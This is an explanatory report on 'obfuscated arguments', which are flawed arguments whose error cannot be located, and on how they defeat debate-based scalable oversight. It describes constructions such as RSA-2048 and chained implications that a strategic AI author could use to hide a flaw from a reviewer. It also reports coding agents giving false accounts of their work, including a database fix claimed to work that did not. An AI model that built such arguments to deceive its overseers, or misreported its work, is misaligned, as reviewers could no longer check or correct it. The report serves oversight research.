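# Obfuscated arguments: when letting reviewers choose what to expand fails to expose a flawed plan

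## What is reviewer-directed drill-down, and why was it expected to catch dishonest authors?

An obfuscated argument is an argument with a fatal flaw that nobody can locate efficiently, even if everybody knows the flaw exists. The term comes from research on scalable oversight, the part of AI safety concerned with how people can supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult to check directly. Obfuscated arguments defeat a method used in several proposals in that field, in which one party breaks the case for its conclusion into parts, and whoever has to accept or reject the conclusion opens only the parts that look doubtful.

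In this report, the author is the person or AI that makes the argument (also called the prover, debater A or Alice in papers). The reviewer is the person, or the weaker but trusted system, that must accept or reject the conclusion (also called the judge). Often there is also a checker, an AI that works against the author and tells the reviewer where to look (also called debater B, the opponent or Bob).

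### A change too long to read

Suppose an AI coding agent proposes a change to a company's software. Programmers call this a pull request, and by custom a colleague reads it before it goes into the product. That custom is under strain. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set the goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of the company's pull requests were labeled as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled roughly twice as many pull requests as before, automated reviewers covered more changes than humans did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so the thinner reading had not visibly harmed the company.

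*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub, and only AI reviewers on most of the others. People may have looked at some of the pull requests with no recorded review. In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, the human-written ones lacked a recorded review slightly more often (35% against 29%).

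A reviewer who cannot read everything usually relies on the author's own account of the work, which can be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to repair a program that kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything else looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine that should have created the tables had skipped every instruction, because each block of instructions began with a comment. Yang and colleagues also checked 435 work reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

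*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) reports a far lower figure, 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests, but it counts only descriptions that clearly failed to match the code. These were identified with a rough automatic measure that missed nearly half of the mismatches in a hand-checked sample. The agent's claim that its database repair worked was false, but the repair would probably have passed this test because the agent had changed the code it said it had changed.

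In reviewer-directed drill-down, the reviewer, or a checker acting for the reviewer, picks one claim, and the author has to expand it into the subclaims that support it. The reviewer then picks one of those to expand, and so on, whereas in a summary the author decides what the reviewer sees. The conclusion and its layers of subclaims form an argument tree, whose leaves are claims small enough for the reviewer to judge directly.

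Any design that separates planning from evaluation faces the same choice. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler proposes that some AI systems draw up plans, others criticise them and others carry them out. The follow-up, *Role Architectures*, specifies that humans choose among the plans. They need to know what the plans contain to choose sensibly, so once the plans are too large to read in full, the design needs either trustworthy summaries or a way to examine any part of a plan in detail.

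Drill-down helps against a fallible author, who wants the conclusion to be right but may make mistakes. A single request to show the new tables would have exposed the database failure. Safety researchers were drawn to the method because they hoped it would also work against a strategic author, who wants the argument accepted whether or not its conclusion is right and shapes it to win acceptance. They expected this because the author must commit to a set of claims before learning which one the other side will open, just as an accountant who doesn't know which receipts the auditor will ask for needs all of them to be in order.

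### From a whole pull request to one version number

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with a large pull request that a human has no time to study. One AI, the author, has written the code, and a second AI, the checker, reviews it. The checker claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function on that input step by step and maintains that the value is right. The checker picks one step of the trace, a call to a library function (ready-made code that the program borrows), and claims that the library does not behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation. The checker replies that the production environment, where the live product runs, has a version of the library that differs from that documentation.

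The human then looks up the version number. The dispute has narrowed from thousands of lines of code to one fact that takes a moment to check, and the human has read almost none of those lines. This worked because the checker knew, or could find out, that the library was the problem. A reviewer working alone might have opened twenty other functions first, and a strategic author would have made sure the faulty one looked dull.

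Few disputes can be settled by checking a single fact such as a version number. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that completes a whole social science research project. Such a project involves many small decisions that could reasonably have gone another way. It also has unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper may not notice that the AI broke such a rule, but a checker that can demand the steps behind a number it chooses has a better chance.

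Drill-down becomes more attractive as the argument grows. If the author splits the conclusion into four subclaims, splits each of those into four, and continues for ten levels, the tree has 4¹⁰ leaves, or 1,048,576. A tree with q branches at each split and d levels has q^d leaves. A reviewer who spent one minute on each leaf would need about two years, working day and night. Following a single path from the conclusion to a leaf takes ten choices, and the reviewer sees forty subclaims and has to judge one leaf. An eleventh level would bring the tree to more than four million leaves but add only one choice to the path.

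One path can be enough to expose a false conclusion. If the subclaims together imply the conclusion, and the conclusion is false, then at least one subclaim is false. (If they do not imply it, the checker can dispute that step instead.) A checker who picks a false subclaim at every level forces the author to defend a falsehood all the way down, until the reviewer is shown a false leaf. But if only one leaf in the tree is false, and every other false claim is false because of it, ten random choices lead to that leaf only about once in a million attempts. The method therefore depends on the checker being able to tell which subclaim is false at each level.

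### The 2018 debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a game for training AI systems. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. At the end, a human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each AI is the author of its own answer and checks its opponent's.

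Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument instead of listing every advantage of every destination, and a debater who abandons the line (by switching to Hawaii, say) loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's opening move was good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. When both sides choose their best moves, the one path they follow is evidence about the whole tree.

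The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, the best strategy for both AIs is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and systems trained on wins and losses should learn to do so. After training, the system can answer without a debate. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

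"AI Safety via Debate" reported one small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. Then two players, one honest and one assigned to lie, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% when the liar could leave it open. The gap fits the idea that much of the improvement comes from making the liar commit to an answer. The experiment is weak evidence about long arguments, though, because the players could not lie about a pixel and planned their moves with full access to the judge.

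The reviewer does not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagined a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics unfamiliar to the judge, where the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference whose logic a layperson can follow without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also noted that the two sides must be roughly equal in strength, because an author who is far abler than the checker may tell lies that the checker cannot refute. To keep the sides equal, they proposed training two copies of the same model against each other.

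### The PSPACE result and its assumption

Behind the hope stood a theorem from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems demand. In the theorem a simple algorithm takes the place of the human judge. It runs in polynomial time, which means that as questions get longer its work grows no faster than some fixed power of their length, such as the square or the cube. Alone, a judge of this kind can settle the class of questions called P. If an AI may hand it a piece of evidence to check, it can settle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have a proof that is quick to verify. If a second AI may reply, the judge can settle whether the author has a move that survives every possible reply, and each further turn adds another layer of the same kind. In symbols, the author should win on question q exactly when

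∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

where H is the judge, the author picks x₀, x₂ and so on, and the checker picks x₁, x₃ and so on. A standard textbook result states that every problem in the class PSPACE can take this form, with a number of turns that grows only polynomially. PSPACE contains all the yes-or-no questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it had to run. So for any such question a quick judge exists under whom optimal play in the debate yields the right answer.

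Irving and colleagues show the mechanism with prime numbers. The author states how many primes lie below 2ⁿ and how many of those lie in the lower half of that range, and the count for the upper half follows by subtraction. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the checker names that half. The author then splits that half in the same way, and the process repeats until one number remains after n halvings. The judge tests whether that number is prime. For n = 1,000, a thousand rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test settle a claim about a range too large to list.

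A debate that works this way is sound and complete. Soundness means that false conclusions do not win. If a change breaks the login page and the author denies it, the checker can always get the reviewer to reject the change. Completeness means that true conclusions win when the author can justify them. If the login page still works and the author can show why, no objection from the checker can make the reviewer reject the change. Either property is easy to get without the other, since a reviewer who rejects everything is sound and one who accepts everything is complete.

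The theorem guarantees both by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, the judge does very little, but the debaters must know the true count for every interval that comes up. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite needs on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, which for n = 1,000 is 2^500, far beyond any computer. They listed unlimited computing power among the theorem's simplifications, along with a judge who never makes an error, and described the complexity results as only analogies.

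Nobody expected real debaters to have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano recall the hope that a trained model would represent problems compactly, and that a debate would let it unpack only the disputed parts for a human, without ever writing out the full argument. They had even extended the theorem beyond PSPACE, to the larger class NEXP, by letting each side cross-examine a saved copy of the other. They later called the hope "overly optimistic", because a checker with limited computing power may be sure that a conclusion is false and still not know which subclaim to expand. Brown-Cohen, Li and their colleagues designed the later protocols for such limited debaters.

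## How can someone build an argument whose flaw nobody can find?

Someone can build such an argument so that even they don't know where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano, who introduced the term "obfuscated argument", worried about arguments in which a few flawed steps are enough to invalidate the whole, but which are so large that anyone who checks steps more or less at random will probably miss the flawed ones. The most the checker can honestly say about any one step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

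If the author knew where the flaw was, the checker would probably know too, because the debate proposal has two copies of the same model argue against each other. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) makes a similar assumption. When a reader asked what happens if only the author knows where the flaw is, Irving answered that an author should not be able to hide things from a similar model that can see the author's reasoning or context.

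Obfuscated arguments do harm mainly because they look like a certain kind of sound argument. Suppose that a conclusion is true and the case for it is long and conjunctive, meaning that it fails if any one step fails. A dishonest checker claims that there is a mistake somewhere but can't say where. As with an obfuscated argument, the reviewer sees a complicated case that one side trusts because it thinks a flaw is unlikely, while the other side does not trust it. Every step the reviewer opens in the sound argument turns out to be correct, as does almost every step they open in the obfuscated one.

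Barnes and Christiano add the condition that the author of the sound argument must have no way of convincing the reviewer that the checker would have found a flaw if there were one. That claim may be false, the author may not know whether it is true, or the author may know it only from experience and have nothing to show a layperson. Barnes gave an example of such experience on the podcast AXRP (2021). In a debate about mechanics, an argument that goes through all the forces might strike her as fishy, because arguments from energy are generally simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea which ways of arguing were reasonable.

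Asking whether the argument matches how the author actually reached the conclusion doesn't help much. An honest expert may have relied on intuition or a shortcut, and then has to write a quite different argument for a reviewer who has neither.

### An earlier warning about wasted time

A year before Barnes and Christiano's post, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, described a simpler way to keep the truth from a reviewer. In their model, the world is a long list of features, each with a numerical value, and the question depends on some of them. Both debaters can see every feature, and they take turns revealing one at a time to a judge who will look at only a fixed number. Lying about a feature is pointless because the opponent would point it out and the judge could check, but a false answer can still win.

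One way is to bring up distracting evidence. Suppose the answer to a question is 1 by default. It becomes 0 if feature m is exactly 1, unless feature n is also exactly 1, which restores it. Both features are in fact 1, so the right answer is 1. Because these values are unlikely, the judge ignores both possibilities at first. Then the dishonest debater reveals that m is 1. The judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that n is also 1. If k features must all be 1 to restore the answer, responding to a single misleading point takes k turns. With k = 5, ten such points would use up fifty of the honest debater's turns.

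Some questions are harder for the honest debater even without tricks. If the question is whether K features all equal 1, and they do, the honest debater must reveal all K of them, while the opponent only has to talk about something else.

This kind of stalling fails if the debate is long enough. Kovařík and Carey prove that the true answer wins if each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant features, since the honest debater can then reveal everything that matters. Extra turns help there because the honest debater already knows the right reply. Someone checking an obfuscated argument doesn't know it, so they can only use each extra turn to make another guess.

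Kovařík and Carey also considered holding a second debate about whether one of the debaters is arguing fairly, but warned that it might be harder to judge than the original question. A reader later suggested to Barnes and Christiano a similar debate about whether an argument is obfuscated, but that proposal had the same difficulty. An expert may be right to find an argument suspicious but have no reasons that would persuade a layperson.

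### No factor in this interval

The standard illustration uses prime numbers. A whole number above 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it, and composite otherwise. You can learn that a number is composite without learning what divides it. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. The actual remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Some composite numbers pass this check. The Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of it, detects them too and remains fast for numbers with hundreds of digits.

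RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose an author wants to convince a reviewer that it has no prime factors other than itself. The author picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above X. If both claims were true, the conclusion would follow. The author chooses X so that, as far as either side can tell, the two claims are equally likely to be true.

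The checker runs the fast test and knows that at least one of the claims is false, but reviewer-directed drill-down requires the checker to pick one. Say the checker picks the lower range. The author splits that range in two and claims that neither half contains a factor, and the process repeats. If the checker ever picks a range that contains no factor, every claim below it is true, and the debate ends with the reviewer confirming that some particular number does not divide RSA-2048.

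To reliably name the false claim and win, the checker would have to factor the number. A checker who could always tell which half of the range contained a factor could pick that half each time. Because RSA-2048 is smaller than 2²⁰⁴⁸, about 2,048 choices would narrow the range to a single number, which would be a factor. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers.

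Cutting the range into more intervals doesn't help the checker. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that because the number has only two prime factors, at most two of the author's claims can be false, however many intervals there are. With a million intervals, a checker who picks one at random has at most one chance in 500,000 of picking a false claim. The only sure method is to go through them all.

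The example assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Researchers know of no method for ordinary computers whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits, and RSA has relied on that since the 1970s. A fast method would let the checker win, and the example would no longer be an obfuscated argument.

The checker can also make an argument, by explaining the fast test, proving that the test is never wrong when it calls a number composite, and reporting that it calls RSA-2048 composite. The author can likewise reply that this proof contains a mistake that is too hard to find. Each side then has an argument that the other calls flawed without saying where.

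Even so, Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. The proof for the fast test is fairly short, and the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them see quickly whether a step in it holds, so nobody finding a mistake is good evidence that there is none. Failing to find a factor of RSA-2048 is very weak evidence that none exists, because everybody fails at that. A reviewer who understands the difference can reject arguments of the form "no factor here". The 2024 post also sketches a trick the checker might use to expose the author's bluff in this case.

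Barnes and Christiano were more worried about arguments with no such telltale sign, and noted that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a programming example that looks nothing like cryptography, a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but it is hard to say where, and whoever wrote it probably doesn't know either.

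### Spreading one falsehood over a thousand claims

Barnes and Christiano's second construction replaces factoring with pure logic. The argument's author wants to defend a false claim F. The statement A ⇒ F means "if A, then F" and is false only when A is true and F is false.

To argue for a false conclusion F, someone can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, and claim both A and A ⇒ F. Together, these claims imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, and otherwise it is A. The checker can follow all this and still only guess which claim is false, with an even chance of being right.

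Next the author splits each of the two claims. To defend A, the author picks another even-odds statement, B, and claims that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, the author picks an even-odds statement, C, and claims that C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and that (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Each pair implies the claim above it, so the checker cannot fault the reasoning. The argument now has four leaves, and which of them is false depends on A, B and C.

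| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | false | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | false |
| false | true | either | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | false | true | true |

Every row contains exactly one false leaf, and if A, B and C are independent coin tosses, each row has a probability of one quarter. The checker started with a claim that was certainly false and now has four claims, each 75% likely to be true.

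The argument defends A with B ⇒ A instead of B because B ⇒ A is true whenever A is true. If A were true and B false, using B would put a false claim beneath a true one, and the tree would fill with false claims for the checker to find. With B ⇒ A, true claims have only true claims beneath them, and the false claims all lie on a single path.

The author can repeat the procedure to any depth. After k levels, one of the 2^k leaves is false. At ten levels, that is one leaf in 1,024, so an honest checker would judge any particular leaf 99.9% likely to be true. A reviewer who checks twenty different leaves has about a 2% chance of finding the false one. If the reviewer initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or obfuscated, finding all twenty leaves correct would lower the probability of obfuscation only from 50% to about 49.5%. The author has to write only the splits that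 someone asks to see.

The position of the false leaf depends on only ten of the coin tosses, so a checker who could settle those ten could find it directly. The construction therefore requires the author to have a supply of statements that matter to the question and that neither side can settle. It also requires the reviewer to treat something like (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A as a normal step in an argument, which written this way it plainly isn't. It does show that the rules of logic alone do not stop an author from spreading a single falsehood across as many statements as the author likes.

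### The recipe for ordinary claims

Barnes and Christiano give a looser version for arguments in plain language. The argument's author starts with an answer to defend, true or not, and looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The author then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports each of those two claims in the same way.

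Suppose an AI agent has written a payment program and claims that it never charges a customer twice. It sometimes does, but neither the agent nor the checker knows why. One part of the program resends a payment when the connection drops. The agent claims that this part never causes a double charge, and that if this part is safe, the whole program is safe. If the program were safe, both claims would be true. But the fault is either in that part, which makes the first claim false, or elsewhere, which makes the second false. If the two are about equally likely, the checker cannot tell which claim to attack. Whichever claim the checker picks, the agent can divide the code in question, either the resending part or the rest of the program, in the same way.

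The subclaim must meet two more requirements. It must sound like something an honest author would say, or the reviewer will become suspicious. It must also be substantive enough that, if it were false but everybody assumed it was true, the author could use it to support the answer. The second requirement exists because undisputed claims are accepted for the time being. Barnes and Christiano reason that after many rounds, the author is either defending something true or is allowed to assume many false claims about the subject. With enough false assumptions, it is easy to make a false answer look well supported.

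An author can follow this recipe without knowing whether the answer is right. They only need a sense of which subclaims have close to even odds of being true, so the method suits a strategic author. A fallible author could accidentally produce much the same argument by dividing up a program whose bug nobody has understood.

The recipe looks mechanical, but Barnes has come to doubt that it works for every claim. In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, she wrote that it was "definitely plausible" that it fails for arbitrary propositions, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The payment program suggests why it might. The agent needs an even split at every level, but programmers know that some kinds of code break more often than others. If the checker's hunch at each level is right 70% of the time, a single descent through ten levels reaches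 the false leaf about 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing. If the hunches are right 90% of the time, it reaches the false leaf 35% of the time, and a few repeated debates would probably expose the flaw. A flaw is locatable if the checker can trace it this way, level by level and better than by guessing.

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raised a similar objection. An obfuscated argument has to spread its probability of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard elsewhere, because a lie about most subjects soon contradicts something else the liar has said. The reply under the post was that weak versions are probably common. When the task is to find the best of something, an author can offer the best answer so far while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, a checker with more time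 or computing power can do that work and win. Factoring is different because there is almost no partial progress between knowing no factor and having one, so somewhat more effort doesn't help the checker. Nobody has ruled out obfuscated arguments in general, which would require showing that gaps this wide always come with extra structure the checker could exploit.

In 2020, the main evidence that the recipe could work outside mathematics was a set of arguments that Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues had built for a few physics questions. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast the following year that, from looking over these arguments, they thought a practised debater could get good at producing them. She added that they had not robustly shown this by experiment and that other people should not necessarily believe it.

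## Did people manage this in real debates?

The physics arguments came from experiments in which people stood in for AIs. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people who understood a physics puzzle, for a reviewer who did not. One debater defended the right answer and had to be honest. The other defended a clearly worse answer and could be as devious as they liked. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) explains why experiments with people could be informative about AIs. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers, and training an AI on a layperson's ratings would create the same incentive. Rules that kept a human expert honest might therefore also work for an AI.

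Most of the questions came from Epstein's *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). The team wanted questions that the debaters understood thoroughly but that still confused reviewers. A question about slinkies was unsuitable because videos showed what the slinky did, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why.

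The team wanted reviewers to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Many of the workers it hired online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so it introduced a short test. To qualify, a reviewer had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and miss at least one physics problem from a set much easier than the ones in the debates. The people who passed could follow an argument but could not work out the physics for themselves.

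In the early debates, even smart, motivated reviewers who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate did not reliably find the right answer. The team concluded that it had to change the rules.

### Which tricks did the rules stop?

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they wanted, a few hundred characters at a time. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or change the subject. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Debaters repeated the most compelling parts of their arguments, and reviewers lost track of which objections anyone had answered.

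To stop this evasion, the team introduced structured rounds. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and then objected to the other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. This applies drill-down to both debaters' arguments. Changing the subject no longer helped, because the next round covered only the disputed claim.

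A dishonest debater could still mislead the reviewer by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making only true claims within that breakdown, which left the honest debater no false claim to pick. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had just said. The honest debater could choose to expand that question and explain why the claims, though true, did not support the conclusion.

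Ambiguous wording caused more trouble. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, making the water spill over. If "the iceberg" means the ice together with its air bubble, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. If it means only the ice, displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The honest debater found it hard to show the reviewer in only 250 characters that the meaning had changed.

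The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the claim now in dispute. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest debater can also ask several times and, if the answers vary, show the reviewer the contradiction. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same device as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking them to commit to an answer.

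Barnes told Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, that she had first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many possible claims. Cross-examination has a similar effect without the writing. It is easy to do with software but impossible with people, so the team used substitutes. In one version, the debate went back to the original statement whenever a debater's explanation of it surprised the other side. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement answered the question about it.

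The debates also needed a rule for who chose the next claim to expand. If the two sides took control at random, a dishonest debater could ask the same question on every turn, and the debate might never reach a claim the reviewer could judge. The team considered this as bad as a dishonest win, since a method that keeps producing draws is useless. Under the new rule, a debater who wanted to choose had to give up a small part of their score. If only one was willing, that debater chose, and if both were, one of them was picked at random. An honest debater who knew where the mistake was could give up points in several rounds, reach the mistake, win and recover the points, but a dishonest debater who gave up points to search a sound argument would find no mistake and lose them.

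The last of these changes dealt with exaggerated certainty. Debaters had to be able to state probabilities, because experts are often unsure. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the reward goes to whoever gave the better answer once the truth is known, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they had given to the truth. The dishonest debater then scores slightly higher than the honest one 98 times, but falls behind by about 260 times as much in each of the other two cases, so exaggerating lowers their average score.

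### Who chose what to expand?

Each version of the structured rules gave the honest debater some control over what the debate examined next. Under the 2019 rules, the next round had to be about an objection that one debater had raised and the other had refused to concede. Barnes and colleagues had not settled who should pick among several such objections, so they assumed the worst case, that the dishonest debater would pick. The honest debater decided which of the opponent's claims to dispute, but the opponent could steer the debate away from the best objection. The payment rules gave the honest debater far more control, because that debater could buy the choice in any round and lost it only when the opponent also paid and won the draw.

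The reviewer never chose what to expand. Barnes explained to Filan that a reviewer would always be guessing, while the debaters know which line of attack will eventually expose a lie. Every version of the rules relied on debaters knowing this, and Barnes had already run into a case where she didn't.

In 2019 she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure the distances must be equal if no energy was lost to friction or anything else, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would go farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not point to the mistake.

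She could have answered with the perpetual motion argument, which is simpler and perhaps more convincing. But then the reviewer would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and the team doubted that reviewers could do that in subjects they didn't understand. Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

Paying for the choice doesn't help a checker in that position, because they would still be guessing. A rule about dependent claims has the same limit. Suppose an author claims A and B, and the checker knows only that they can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano let the checker express this by giving A a 50% chance of being true, and B no chance if A is true. This records the checker's doubt, but the next round still has to be about either A or B.

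Barnes and colleagues also gave an example in which the checker fails even though the author's claims contain many errors. Both debaters know how many numbers in some very large range have a certain property. For smaller parts of the range they can only estimate the number, unless the part is small enough to count exactly. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 1,000 too high, splits the range in half and adds about 500 to the estimate for each half. Both claims are probably wrong, but the honest debater's estimates are too rough to show it. After ten halvings the average excess per part is about 1. If it takes another ten to reach a part small enough to count, the claim about that part is probably correct, and the honest debater loses.

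In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to play the dishonest side. She wanted people who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, and reviewers would have five minutes to judge the final round. The team still thought that an honest debater who understood the answer and had practised a little should win. Four months later, Barnes and Christiano announced that a dishonest debater could often create an obfuscated argument, and that they had no fix.

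### The published argument trees

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published three of these arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, each laid out as a tree. Each point in a tree, called a node, is a question with an honest answer and a dishonest one. The dishonest answers on one level are supposed to imply the dishonest answer on the level above. The flaw is either a place where that implication fails or a question whose dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest one.

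Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake except by looking at every node, because none of the early splits gave any sign of which half contained it. A reader noticed that the honest debater in the tree about the ball had spread their doubt equally over the claims, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, they published parts of two trees for honest arguments. Each had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at a leaf was between about 100% and 96%, so the opponent accepted that even the most doubtful leaf was very probably true. Doubts that small can still make a long argument unlikely to be right. If thirty independent steps each had a 96% chance of being right, there would be only a 29% chance that all of them were.

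Such a small disagreement is also hard for a reviewer to settle. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true and the opponent gives it 96%. With logarithmic scoring, the reviewer has to be about 98.9% sure the leaf is true before the honest debater has the higher expected score. Barnes and Christiano found that reviewers would often need to be at least 99% confident, and thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

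One of the honest trees, for a puzzle about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. According to its notes, the honest side would probably lose if a reviewer judged one of those nodes. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

### How strong is the evidence?

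The trees make a plausible case, but the researchers wrote the dishonest ones themselves, and neither post reports how often reviewers picked the right answer. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically", with the caveat that AI models might be able to use this strategy even if people are not naturally good at it, so a failure by human debaters would not rule it out. Some documents linked from the December post are private, and a reader who asked for the questions and arguments to be released got no answer there.

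It is also unclear how much a dishonest debater gains from obfuscation without structured rounds. Barnes and Christiano included examples from ordinary written debates, but noted that a dishonest debater there already has plenty of other ways to confuse matters.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that much of the work on debate since the original proposal has been theoretical. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a later, larger test with human debaters. The study recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue over hard reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories. Reviewers could not read the story and saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations. They were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of the time when they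 questioned a single adviser who had been told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. But their debaters could quote the story word for word, and settling a question took only 3.5% of the text on average. A long chain of physics reasoning has no such text to quote. The researchers also cautioned that a strong dishonest strategy might exist that their debaters had not found or had given up on too easily.

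## Why not simply reject long arguments that cannot be checked in full?

A reviewer who rejected every long argument they could not check in full would never be misled by an obfuscated one, but they would also reject correct long arguments, because they could not tell the two apart. The policy keeps soundness (false conclusions no longer win) at the expense of completeness, since true conclusions that need a long justification would be rejected too.

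Barnes says she always saw this as a problem of completeness. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented a new debate protocol in June 2025, she praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. When Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why, Barnes replied that the protocol did not solve the examples she and Christiano had given in 2020. They had asked how to tell certain sound arguments from obfuscated ones, and had never denied that a reviewer could get soundness "by just ignoring any arguments that are plausibly obfuscated."

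### What does rejecting them cost?

In the RSA-2048 example, each side says that the other's argument contains a mistake too hard to find. A reviewer who rejects every argument accused of this has to reject both and learns nothing, although one of them is a correct proof. The accusation can be made without knowing of any mistake, so under this policy either side could block any argument too long to read.

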